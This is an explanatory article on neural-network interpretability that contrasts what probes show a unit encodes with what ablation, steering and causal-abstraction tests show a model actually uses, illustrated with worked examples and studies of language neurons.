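# Encoding versus use in neural networks: what probes and causal interventions show about which units matter

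## What it means to encode a property and what it means to use it

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's output by what happens inside the network. Much of this work matches internal components to named properties, such as the language of a text or the tense of a verb. Researchers can support a match by observing a component and showing that its activity tracks the property, or by changing the component and showing that the output changes. The two methods often give different results about which components matter.

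A component of a neural network encodes a property if an observer can predict the property from the component's activity. For example, a neuron in a language model that is active on Hindi text and silent on everything else encodes whether the input is Hindi. Watching this neuron does not show whether the model needs it to write Hindi. The neuron might make Hindi words more likely in the output, or hundreds of others might do the same job well enough that removing it would have no noticeable effect. To find out, researchers have to change the neuron's value while keeping the input and the rest of the network the same, and the model uses the neuron if the output changes.

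Neurons of roughly this kind exist. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 54 prompts asking for the opposite of a word, six in each of nine languages. They used gradients to estimate each neuron's attribution, which is how much it contributes to the model's top-scoring next words. Neuron 742 in the last layer had an average attribution of 24.13% on the Hindi prompts and 0.00% on the others, and this score alone separated the six Hindi prompts from the remaining 48. Attribution is better evidence than activity because it also reflects the neuron's likely influence. But it estimates the effect of changing the neuron without actually changing it, and this result rests on only six Hindi prompts. In the same test, the researchers found hundreds of neurons that strongly encode language, but none that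 controls the output language by itself.

### Neurons and sparse features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, networks that pass every token through a stack of layers. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) describe the residual stream as a channel shared by the layers. It is a running vector of numbers for each token, and every layer reads from it and adds its own result back. Attention blocks move information between token positions, and feed-forward blocks, or MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), process each position separately.

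An MLP expands the vector it reads into a much longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and then compresses the list to the original size. Each entry in the long list is an MLP neuron, and its value on a given token is its activation. In the simplest design the activations are

$$a = \sigma(W x + b),$$

where $x$ is the vector that the MLP reads, $W$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. Llama models multiply two such expansions together, so an activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and a neuron "fires" when its activation lies well away from zero on either side. (Neuron 742 responds to Hindi on its negative side.) Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons in each, or about 459,000 in all.

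It makes sense to study single neurons because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which makes a neuron more likely to have a meaning on its own. Many neurons still don't have one. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in early layers that respond to many unrelated phrases.

Sparse autoencoders are one answer to that problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It turns a layer's vector $x$ into a longer list of features,

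$$f = g(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

and then has to rebuild $x$ from that list while only a few of the features are active at a time. Each feature stands for one direction in the space of activations, and the rebuilt vector is a weighted sum of the active directions. The hope is that a sparse feature will follow one recognizable property where a neuron follows several. The rebuilding is never exact, though, and Arora and colleagues count the leftover error among their reasons for going back to neurons. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, work with both and call either one a unit. A unit is thus an MLP neuron or a sparse feature, whichever one the researcher probes or changes.

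### Next-token prediction and perplexity

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity summarizes how well it does this on a particular text. If the model gave probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ to the tokens that actually followed, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i\right),$$

which is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. Take a text of two tokens, before and after a researcher switches off a unit:

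- Before: probabilities 1/2 and 1/8, geometric mean 1/4, perplexity 4.
- After: probabilities 1/4 and 1/16, geometric mean 1/8, perplexity 8.

A perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The perplexity ratio here is 8 divided by 4, or 2, and any ratio above 1 means the text became harder to predict. Many papers instead report the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, so a percentage change in one is not the same percentage change in the other. For example, an 8% rise in loss from 3 to 3.24 raises perplexity by about 27%.

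Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it didn't write. An intervention could make a model worse at predicting a Hindi newspaper without stopping it from answering in Hindi when a user asks it to, so testing whether the model can still write Hindi also requires examining the text it generates.

### Probing, ablating and steering

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations while the network stays frozen. In an example from *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024), the probe receives the activations for "The cat meows for dinner" and has to return determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. For a single Hindi neuron, the probe is little more than a threshold on one number. Researchers score a probe's predictions on text it was not trained on, using accuracy or F1 for categories and $R^2$, the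 share of variance explained, for numerical properties. F1 is high only if the probe catches most of the Hindi and raises few false alarms.

The score depends heavily on what the researcher puts in the comparison set. Marathi and Nepali share the Devanagari script with Hindi, so a neuron that responds to the script alone could separate Hindi perfectly from English but not from Marathi or Nepali. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that neuroscientists also predict in the other direction, asking how much of a unit's activity a property explains. The two directions can give different results, because a neuron may reliably identify Hindi even though most of the variation in its activity is related to something else.

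Ablation replaces a unit's activation with zero or an average value while the model runs, and the later layers compute with the replacement. Researchers measure the resulting change in the output as a rise in loss, a perplexity ratio or a distance between the old and new probabilities for the next token. Since any damage to a network might make it somewhat worse, they also need a control that ablates an equal number of randomly chosen units in the same way. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) includes such a control for its zeroing of language and culture neurons, and zeroing the random neurons had a negligible effect on perplexity.

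The result of an ablation depends on the value that replaces the neuron's activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) objects to using zero because it is an arbitrary value to the model. If a neuron hovers around 3 on ordinary text and climbs to 5 on Hindi, setting it to zero removes the Hindi signal but also gives later layers a value they may never have received. Mean ablation instead uses the neuron's average over some reference text, and resample ablation uses its activation on a different, specific input. The choice of value can also make the experiment's question more precise. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) takes a neuron that distinguishes German from English, fixes it at its average activation on English text, and measures how much worse the model then predicts German.

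Steering adds to an activation, or amplifies it, to change the output in a chosen way. With a direction $d$, such as that of a sparse feature, and a strength $\alpha$, the intervention is $a \leftarrow a + \alpha d$. For a single neuron, researchers can multiply its activation by $\alpha$. They then report how the behaviour changes with $\alpha$, usually as the probability of a particular answer or the share of outputs that show the behaviour.

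Arora and colleagues did this with one neuron on 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", varying $\alpha$ from 0 to 2. In most cases they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. At $\alpha = 0$ their intervention is the same as zero ablation, so the two procedures differ mainly in purpose.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A unit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the output worse, and sufficient if changing it produces the behaviour. Ablation tests necessity and steering tests sufficiency. The Hindi neuron would be necessary if zeroing it made Hindi text clearly harder to predict, and sufficient if raising its activity on an English prompt made the model answer in Hindi. A unit could meet either condition without the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an ablation result applies only to the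 kind of text tested, that a steering result applies only to its context, and that both methods can create activations the network would never produce on its own.

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether a model uses a language neuron. They studied neurons that fire almost only on French, in models that are small by present standards. In a model with 70 million parameters and about 12,000 neurons, zeroing one such neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 neurons, zeroing one neuron raised it by 0.2%. The loss on other kinds of text hardly rose. A probe would have identified the neuron in either model, yet the larger model predicted French almost as well without it. Necessity comes in degrees, so whether a 0.2% increase shows that the model needs the neuron depends on the threshold one chooses.

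Whether a unit appears to be used also depends on how many units the researcher removes together. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports six neurons, in six layers of Llama 3.1 8B, that promote words starting with a vowel after the article "an". Zeroing all six changes the model's top continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". The paper measures the change in predictions with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Over 8,000 prompts ending in "an", the median divergence was 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons left it near zero for most prompts. Removing any one of the original six does almost no damage, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would have concluded that the model did not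 need them.

Shilov and colleagues use "sufficiency" in a different sense. They keep the six neurons, along with four that are active on nearly everything, and zero the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those six layers, rather than increasing the six neurons' activations. The median divergence was then only 0.053, so the six could replace the full set of MLP neurons in their layers on this task. However, the attention blocks and the other 26 layers were still running, and the result does not show whether activating the six neurons in other contexts would produce a vowel.

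*Neural FOXP2* (2026) changes the meaning of "necessary" in a similar way. It presents a method for steering a model towards Hindi as its default language, and it calls a component necessary if the method works much worse without it. The model's ordinary Hindi might not depend on that component at all.

### Recording and lesion studies

Neuroscientists made the same distinction long before language models existed. They can record from a brain region while an animal performs a task and look for activity that correlates with the behaviour. They can also test whether the behaviour suffers when the region is damaged by a lesion or temporarily silenced with a drug. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on the auditory cortex, treats inactivation as the test of whether a region is necessary and stimulation as the complementary test of sufficiency. In one experiment it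 describes, electrically stimulating one auditory area biased a monkey's judgements of sounds, but stimulating another area did not.

In a well-known case, recording from a brain area and inactivating it led to different conclusions about its role. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of the monkey brain change their firing as the animal decides which way a cloud of dots is moving, so for years LIP was a leading candidate for where such decisions form. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded this activity, then silenced the area and found no effect on the animals' choices.

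Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) found an effect where that experiment had suggested encoding without use. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, they silenced about one and a half times as much cortex, in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys, and followed the effect trial by trial. All four monkeys became biased against choices on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere. In most sessions the bias had almost gone after 500 trials, although the drug was still working, and in the three monkeys given the drug it also weakened from one session to the next. Other tissue had evidently taken over. Their conclusion that "causation does not imply necessity" applies to any ablation with a null result.

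Interpretability researchers adopted both the methods and the distinction. Ivanova and colleagues trace the probe to neuroscientists who trained classifiers on brain activity in the early 2000s, and several groups brought the technique to artificial networks around 2016. Ivanova and colleagues recommend first using a probe to find the pattern of activity that goes with a property, then intervening to remove or alter that pattern. Intervening is far easier in a network than in a brain. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, observe that a network is a closed and fully controlled system, in which an experimenter can read and overwrite any internal value. A model's weights also stay fixed during an ablation, so it cannot learn to compensate for the damage over several sessions, as the monkeys did. It can still have spare neurons that do the same work,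 like the other five that help produce "an".

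## Why encoding and use can come apart

Spare neurons are one reason why a network may not need a unit that encodes a property. There are others, and they follow from how researchers calculate a probe's score and an ablation's effect. For a single unit with activation $a$ and a numerical property $y$, the best linear probe scores

$$R^2=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(a,y)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(a)\,\operatorname{Var}(y)}.$$

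The formula describes how the unit's activation varies with the property across inputs. It does not include the layers after the unit, so deleting them all would not change the score.

An ablation effect depends on exactly those layers. Let $M(a)$ be a number taken from the output, such as the log-probability of the correct next token, when the unit's activation is $a$ and everything else about the run stays the same. Replacing $a$ with $a+\delta$ changes this number by

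$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)\approx\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\,\delta.$$

The derivative, or gradient, measures how much a small change in the unit's activation changes the output. Zero ablation sets the change in activation to $\delta=-a$, and mean ablation sets it to $\delta=\bar a-a$, where $\bar a$ is the unit's average activation. None of these definitions involves the property $y$.

A unit's probe score and the effect of ablating it can therefore change independently. Doubling the unit's outgoing weights roughly doubles the effect of ablation without changing the probe score. Adding 10 to the unit's activation on every input, and adjusting the next layer's bias to compensate, changes neither the probe score nor the network's outputs, but zero ablation now removes an extra 10 from the activation.

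### The gradient approximation

Measuring the exact effect takes a separate run of the model for every unit, whereas one backward pass gives the gradients for all of them. Researchers call the shortcut attribution patching. Zhang and Wang (2026) work out in *When Attribution Patching Lies* what it omits:

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)=\nabla M\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta+\text{a third-order remainder}.$$

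Here $a$ can stand for several activations at once, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the output curves as the activations change. Suppose a unit with activation 6 sets the probability of an answer through the curve $p=1/(1+e^{-a})$. The probability is then 99.8%, where the curve is almost flat. The gradient-based estimate is therefore that zeroing the unit will lower the probability by 1.5 percentage points, but zeroing it lowers the probability to 50%.

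*AtP* (2024) reports many misses of this kind where a model's attention weights are saturated. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated effects with measured ones and found an $R^2$ of only 0.27, with estimates about twice too large. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the layers after the unit. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component, and the two were nearly uncorrelated. They suggest comparing the second-order term with the gradient estimate. If the two are about equal, the estimate may have the wrong size or even the wrong sign, and finding the unit's effect requires an intervention or a correction to the estimate.

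The approximation also covers interventions on a direction instead of a unit. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between a layer's states on two inputs, and let $d$ be a direction of length 1. As Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?*, copying over only the part of $\Delta$ that lies along $d$ has an effect of about

$$(\nabla M\cdot d)\,(d\cdot\Delta).$$

Patching a direction $d$ from one input to another changes the output only if the two inputs differ along $d$ and the output depends on $d$. A probe tests only whether inputs differ along $d$. Interpretability researchers call a direction disconnected if it varies with the input but does not affect the output, and dormant if changing it would affect the output but it does not vary with the input.

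### A unit with no outgoing weight

Geiger and colleagues (2021) build a tiny network that adds three digits $i$, $j$ and $k$. Its hidden units are $u_1=i+j$, $u_2=i+j+k$ and $u_3=k$, and their output weights are 0, 1 and 0. Given the digits 1, 2 and 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe can read $i+j$ from $u_1$ without error, but setting $u_1$ to 0 or 1,000 leaves the output at 6 because $u_1$ has an output weight of 0.

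If we change the output weights to 1, 0 and 1, the output is $(i+j)+k$, which is the same sum. Every hidden unit has the same activation as before on every input, so every possible probe gets the same score on both networks. No recording of activations and outputs could distinguish them. However, zeroing $u_1$ now drops the output from 6 to 3.

Trained networks seldom have weights of exactly zero, but a direction in their activations can still have almost no effect on their output. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines models that process strings of nested brackets. A linear probe can recover how deeply nested the current position is, but removing the directions the probe found barely changes performance on the task. Blocking the model's attention to the most recent unclosed bracket, however, makes performance collapse.

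### A constant unit

Suppose a unit has an activation of 4 on every input and adds 2 to the log-odds of the word "the". No probe can get information about a label from this unit, because its activation never varies. On one input, the rest of the network contributes −1, so the log-odds are 1 and the probability of "the" is 73%. Zeroing the unit lowers the probability to 27%. On another input, the rest contributes 1, and zeroing the unit lowers the probability from 95% to 73%. Mean ablation has no effect on either input, because it replaces the unit's activation with its mean, which is also 4.

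Both ablation results are correct. The network depends on the unit as it would on a bias term, but gets no information about the input from the unit. Zero ablation measures this dependence, while mean ablation measures only the effect of the unit's variation.

Most units vary, but a unit's average activation can still be large compared with its variation. If a unit's activation were 4 on half of the texts and 6 on the other half, zero ablation would change it by 4 or 6, while mean ablation would change it by only 1. So when a study zeroes two groups of units and compares the damage, the result partly reflects their average activations. That could bias the comparison if one group is active on nearly all text and the other is mostly inactive.

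### Duplicate units

Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ both equal 1 when a property is present and 0 when it is absent, and let the output be

$$f=h_1+h_2-h_1h_2.$$

When the property is present, $f=1$. Setting either $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone to zero leaves $f$ at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. Zeroing the units one at a time therefore has no effect, even though the output depends entirely on these two units.

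Units are redundant when several of them supply the same information and the later layers can work with fewer. The six neurons that produce a vowel after "an" are redundant in this way, and redundancy might also explain why zeroing the French neuron in Gurnee and colleagues' larger model affected it so little.

Gradients do not help, because the gradient with respect to $h_1$ is $1-h_2$, which is zero here, and the same holds for $h_2$. A first-order approximation adds these effects, so it predicts that removing both units will also do nothing. The whole drop of 1 comes from the cross term in $H$, which links the two units. Zhang and Wang leave these cross terms out of their unit-by-unit correction because the computation needed to measure them grows with the square of the number of units. One MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 103 million pairs of neurons, and redundancy can involve groups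 much larger than two.

Mean ablation gives a different result in this example. If half the inputs have the property, each unit's average is 0.5, so mean-ablating $h_1$ on an input without the property raises the output from 0 to 0.5. The duplicate can replace a missing signal from $h_1$ but cannot cancel a false one, so mean ablation reveals a dependence that zero ablation misses. For the constant unit, zero ablation revealed the dependence and mean ablation missed it.

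### Filters and patterns

A probe that reads many units has a weight for each, but the size of a weight doesn't reliably show whether the unit encodes the property. If two duplicate units each equal the property's value, weights of 1 and 0 predict the property perfectly, but so do 0 and 1, or 3 and −2.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe a worse case in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One recording channel picks up a signal of interest along with a distractor such as the heartbeat, and another picks up only the distractor. In terms of units,

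$$h_1=s+n,\qquad h_2=n,$$

where $s$ is the property and $n$ is noise. Let $s$ be 1 or −1 and $n$ be 3 or −3, each with equal probability and independently of the other. Alone, $h_1$ explains 10% of the variance in $s$, and $h_2$ explains none. The difference $h_1-h_2$ recovers $s$ exactly. The best probe therefore has weights of 1 and −1, equally strong, though $h_2$ carries no information about the property.

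The uninformative channel can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label and the other has a correlation of 0.04. The best combination of the two reaches 0.92, and it weights the uninformative channel twice as heavily as the informative one.

Haufe and colleagues call the probe's weights a filter, because they say how to combine the channels to extract the signal. The pattern is a separate set of numbers giving the strength of the signal in each channel. For a linear probe with weights $w$ and prediction $\hat s=w^{\top}h$, they prove that the pattern is

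$$A=\frac{\Sigma_h w}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat s)},$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example, $\operatorname{Var}(\hat s)=1$ and

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}10&9\\9&9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

which correctly places the property in $h_1$ only.

The pattern identifies the units that encode the property, but not the ones the network uses. If the later layers compute $h_1-h_2$, they need $h_2$ to recover the property fully, even though $h_2$ alone carries no information about it. Zeroing $h_2$ leaves them with $s+n$, and the share of variance they can recover falls from 100% to 10%. Mean ablation has the same effect because the average of $h_2$ is zero. If the later layers don't use $h_2$, zeroing it has no effect, even though the activations of $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the same in both cases before the ablation.

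The distinction also applies to sparse autoencoders. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) treat the encoder as a detector, whose weights may reflect more than the signal of interest, and the decoder's directions as the features' representations. A probe's weights also do not identify the features a model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) ranked features by their alignment with a truthfulness probe and by their role in the model, and found only about 12% overlap between the two rankings.

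### Traits that are fixed for a whole language

Linguistic typology classifies languages by structural traits, such as whether the verb comes before or after its object. These traits widen the gap between encoding and use, because a trait is the same in every sentence of a language. A unit's variance splits into two parts,

$$\operatorname{Var}(a)=\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[a\mid L]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(a\mid L)\big],$$

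where $L$ is the language. The term $\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[a\mid L])$ is the variation between languages' averages, and it is all that typological alignment takes into account, since researchers calculate that score from a unit's average activity in each language. But a model halfway through a Hindi article has little left to learn about which language it is reading. To choose between two Hindi verbs, it needs information that changes from one sentence to the next.

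A unit could have an activation of 2 on all Hindi, Japanese and Turkish text, where the verb usually follows its object, and 0 on all English and French text, where the verb usually precedes it. The unit would predict this difference in word order perfectly. Copying its activation from one Hindi sentence into another, or replacing it with its Hindi average, would change nothing, because the activation would still be 2 and so $d\cdot\Delta=0$. Replacing it with its average over the five languages, 1.2, would lower it by 0.8, and zeroing it would lower it by 2. Whether the model appears to use the unit on Hindi text therefore depends on which replacement the researcher chooses.

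A unit whose activation $a$ is constant within a language could still affect next-token predictions. Suppose the score for "a verb comes next" is $a\times c$, where $c$ is 1 right after an object and 0 elsewhere. The unit never varies within Hindi, but zeroing it would hurt predictions right after objects, where word order matters. The mathematics gives a reason to expect weak effects from typologically aligned units, but it does not guarantee them.

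A probe's success is also weaker evidence than it seems that a model represents typological traits such as word order. Any layer that identifies a text's language contains enough information to recover all of that language's traits, just as someone who knows a text is in Turkish can look up the word order. A flexible enough probe could do this for the languages it was trained on, even if the model represented nothing about word order itself.

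### Causal abstraction

Saying that a unit "plays the role of" a property is vague, and the theory of causal abstraction turns it into a claim that an experiment can refute. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare a network $\mathcal L$ with a simpler algorithm $\mathcal H$ whose variables have known meanings. An alignment assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of units, together with a rule for translating the group's activations into the variable's values, and it sets the remaining units aside. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

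$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal L_{i})\big)=\mathrm{Solve}\big(\mathcal H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention $i$ that has a counterpart $\omega(i)$ in the algorithm. $\mathrm{Solve}$ gives the values that all the variables take after an intervention, and $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result has to give the same answer as carrying out the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

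Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input and replace some of its activations with those from another input. Consider an algorithm that first computes $S=x+y$ and then $S+z$. On the input (1, 2, 3), replacing $S$ with its value for (4, 5, 6) should give 9 + 3 = 12. The adding network with output weights 1, 0 and 1 also outputs 12 after the same swap in $u_1$, so it passes. The version with weights 0, 1 and 0 still outputs 6, so it fails, even though a probe finds $x+y$ in $u_1$ just as easily.

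Real networks rarely match an algorithm on every swap, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues trained a version of BERT, an early transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then ran swaps on all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples. Probes could recover the relation between the sentences' object phrases from nearly every location the researchers tried, but swaps showed that only a few of those locations held the relation in a form that affected the answer.

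The formal definition of causal abstraction does not limit how complicated the translation rule can be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a limit, and under reasonable assumptions, any network can count as an implementation of any algorithm. Causal abstraction is therefore informative only with an assumption about how networks encode things, so it does not eliminate questions about encoding.

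Searching for the alignment is also risky, even if the rule is linear. Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example in which the input changes the state by $\Delta=(1,0)$ and the output has the gradient $(0,1)$. Copying the whole change has no effect. Copying only the part along the diagonal between them moves the output by $\tfrac12$, because the diagonal combines a disconnected direction, which the input changes but which doesn't affect the output, with a dormant one, which affects the output but which the input doesn't change. A search that rewards large effects tends to find such combinations. On a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, a direction trained this way moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Ablating a neuron chosen in advance avoids this problem because it doesn't involve tuning a direction.

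### What a failed probe rules out

Defenders of probing can reply that a network cannot use information it does not have. If the output depends on the input only through a layer's activations $h$, then

$$I(y;\text{output})\le I(y;h),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. When $h$ contains nothing about the property, neither does anything the network computes from it. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats decodability as necessary for a causal role but not sufficient. Probes can then eliminate candidate layers before anyone pays for interventions, and a property that appears nowhere in a layer needs no further explanation there.

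The argument holds for a set of activations that all information must pass through, such as all token positions in one layer of the residual stream, but not for a single unit. The constant unit and $h_2$ in the noise example carry no information about the property, yet zeroing either can change the output. A failed probe on a single unit shows only that the unit does not supply the property by itself, so ablating a unit with low typological alignment may still be harmful.

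A probe can also miss a property that the units encode. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are each 1 or −1 at random and the property is their product, a linear probe on both does no better than chance, although the next MLP could easily compute the product. Davies and Khakzar point out that linear probes detect only linearly encoded properties, while a very flexible probe can memorize its task whatever the network represents. A null result from a linear probe is therefore weaker evidence than the inequality implies.

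Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches between encoding and use in both directions in a vision transformer they had trained to count shapes. By the middle layers, a probe could recover the count with over 90% accuracy from the token that collects information for the final answer, but swapping that token between images did not change the model's answer until the last layers. In the middle layers, probes found only weak information about the total in the tokens covering the shapes, yet copying one of these tokens from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2.

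This is consistent with the inequality, because low accuracy does not mean zero information, and the linear probes had to predict the exact count from a single token. The swaps were also imprecise. In one test with a three-shape image, copying the token for one shape raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. Still, a researcher who discarded every location with low probe accuracy would have missed tokens that could change the model's answer.

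## Evidence from probes and activation statistics

Probes and activation statistics only require running text through a model and recording its activations. Researchers can score every unit this way with little compute, so they usually use these methods to make the first list of units that might matter. The list's usefulness depends on what they compared the scores with.

### Training a linear probe

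Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. They used almost 40,000 English sentences in which every word carries one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. They ran the sentences through the frozen model and saved the vector $h$ that one layer produced for each word. The probe turns this vector into a probability for each tag,

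$$\hat y=\operatorname{softmax}(Ah+b),$$

where $A$ has one row of weights per tag, $b$ has one number per tag, and softmax rescales the 45 results so that they add up to 1. Training changes only $A$ and $b$, raising the probability of the correct tags. On new sentences, the probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly.

A probe could reach that score without finding any grammar in the layer. "Dog" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that can recognize "dog" from $h$ can memorize its tag. The layer would then encode which word it is processing, and the probe would supply the part of speech.

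### Control tasks

To measure how much a probe can memorize, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random tag, so every "dog" might be tagged as an adverb. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang subtracted the probe's accuracy on this control task from its accuracy on the real one and called the difference selectivity. Work on language neurons uses that word for how far a unit responds to one language only, so "control gap" is clearer.

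| Source of the vectors | Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Control gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The large MLP probe learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is poor evidence about what ELMo encodes. Layer 1 has the higher accuracy on the real tags, but layer 2 has the larger gap between real-tag and random-tag accuracy, probably because individual words are easier to recognize in layer 1. An untrained network comes within a percentage point of ELMo on real-tag accuracy alone.

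*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the control task because its best solution is a lookup table and because it doesn't look much like language. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) finds that control accuracy drops substantially when the probe reads a randomly initialized model. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, which probably also explains why ELMo's two layers differ. The gap is best read as a measure of how much easier the real tags are to learn than arbitrary ones.

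Voita and Titov proposed measuring how easily a probe can learn labels from activations by counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) cites their figures for one layer. Probe accuracy was 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control, but the real labels took 85 kilobits and the control labels took 470.

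A control is useful only if it tests for the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to separate successful from failed states in a model's written-out reasoning. Success rates vary with the position in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by recognizing the position. To control for this, the paper trains other probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes outscore these controls by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a probe that identifies languages, the obvious shortcut is to recognize the script, which a control that uses random word tags would not reveal.

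### Properties that the task did not require

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is present. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network encodes a property when its training gives it no reason to. Their networks learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Some networks trained on 69,652 sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so telling past from present could not help. Others trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

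The researchers then probed both kinds of network for tense, using separate sentences in both tenses. In one architecture, the probe was right 82.8% of the time for the network trained only on the past tense and 82.9% of the time for the other network. Chance was 50%. Probing for whether subjects and objects were singular or plural gave similar results.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the same architecture started with random word vectors, the probes' accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which was still above chance and about equal whether or not tense varied in the training data. In an artificial version of the task, the network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted an irrelevant "c" into a random half of the strings. Probes detected the "c" well above chance,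 though less well in smaller networks.

The experiment used small recurrent networks and would be hard to repeat on a language model, because almost any property of a text helps to predict some next word. It also included no interventions, so it does not show whether a network trained only on the past tense would react to tense when given a present-tense sentence. It does show that a network can encode a property it never needed, so a high probe score is not evidence that the network needs the property.

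### Activation statistics and LAPE

Language Activation Probability Entropy, or LAPE, picks out language-associated units without training a probe. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced it for MLP neurons. For each language $k$, they measure the share of tokens $p^k$ on which a neuron's activation is above zero. They divide each share by the sum over all languages, then take the entropy of the result:

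$$q^k=\frac{p^k}{\sum_m p^m},\qquad \text{LAPE}=-\sum_k q^k\ln q^k.$$

In Llama models, the activation here is the output of the nonlinear function, before the model multiplies it by the second expansion. Consider four neurons and four languages:

| Neuron | Hindi | English | French | Japanese | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.39 |
| C | 60% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.24 |
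| D | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

For neuron A, $q$ is 1 for Hindi and 0 for the other languages, so the entropy is 0, the lowest possible. For neuron B, $q$ is ¼ for every language, so the entropy is $\ln 4\approx1.39$, the highest possible for four languages. Neuron C fires three times as often on Hindi as on any other language, but its entropy is much closer to B's than to A's.

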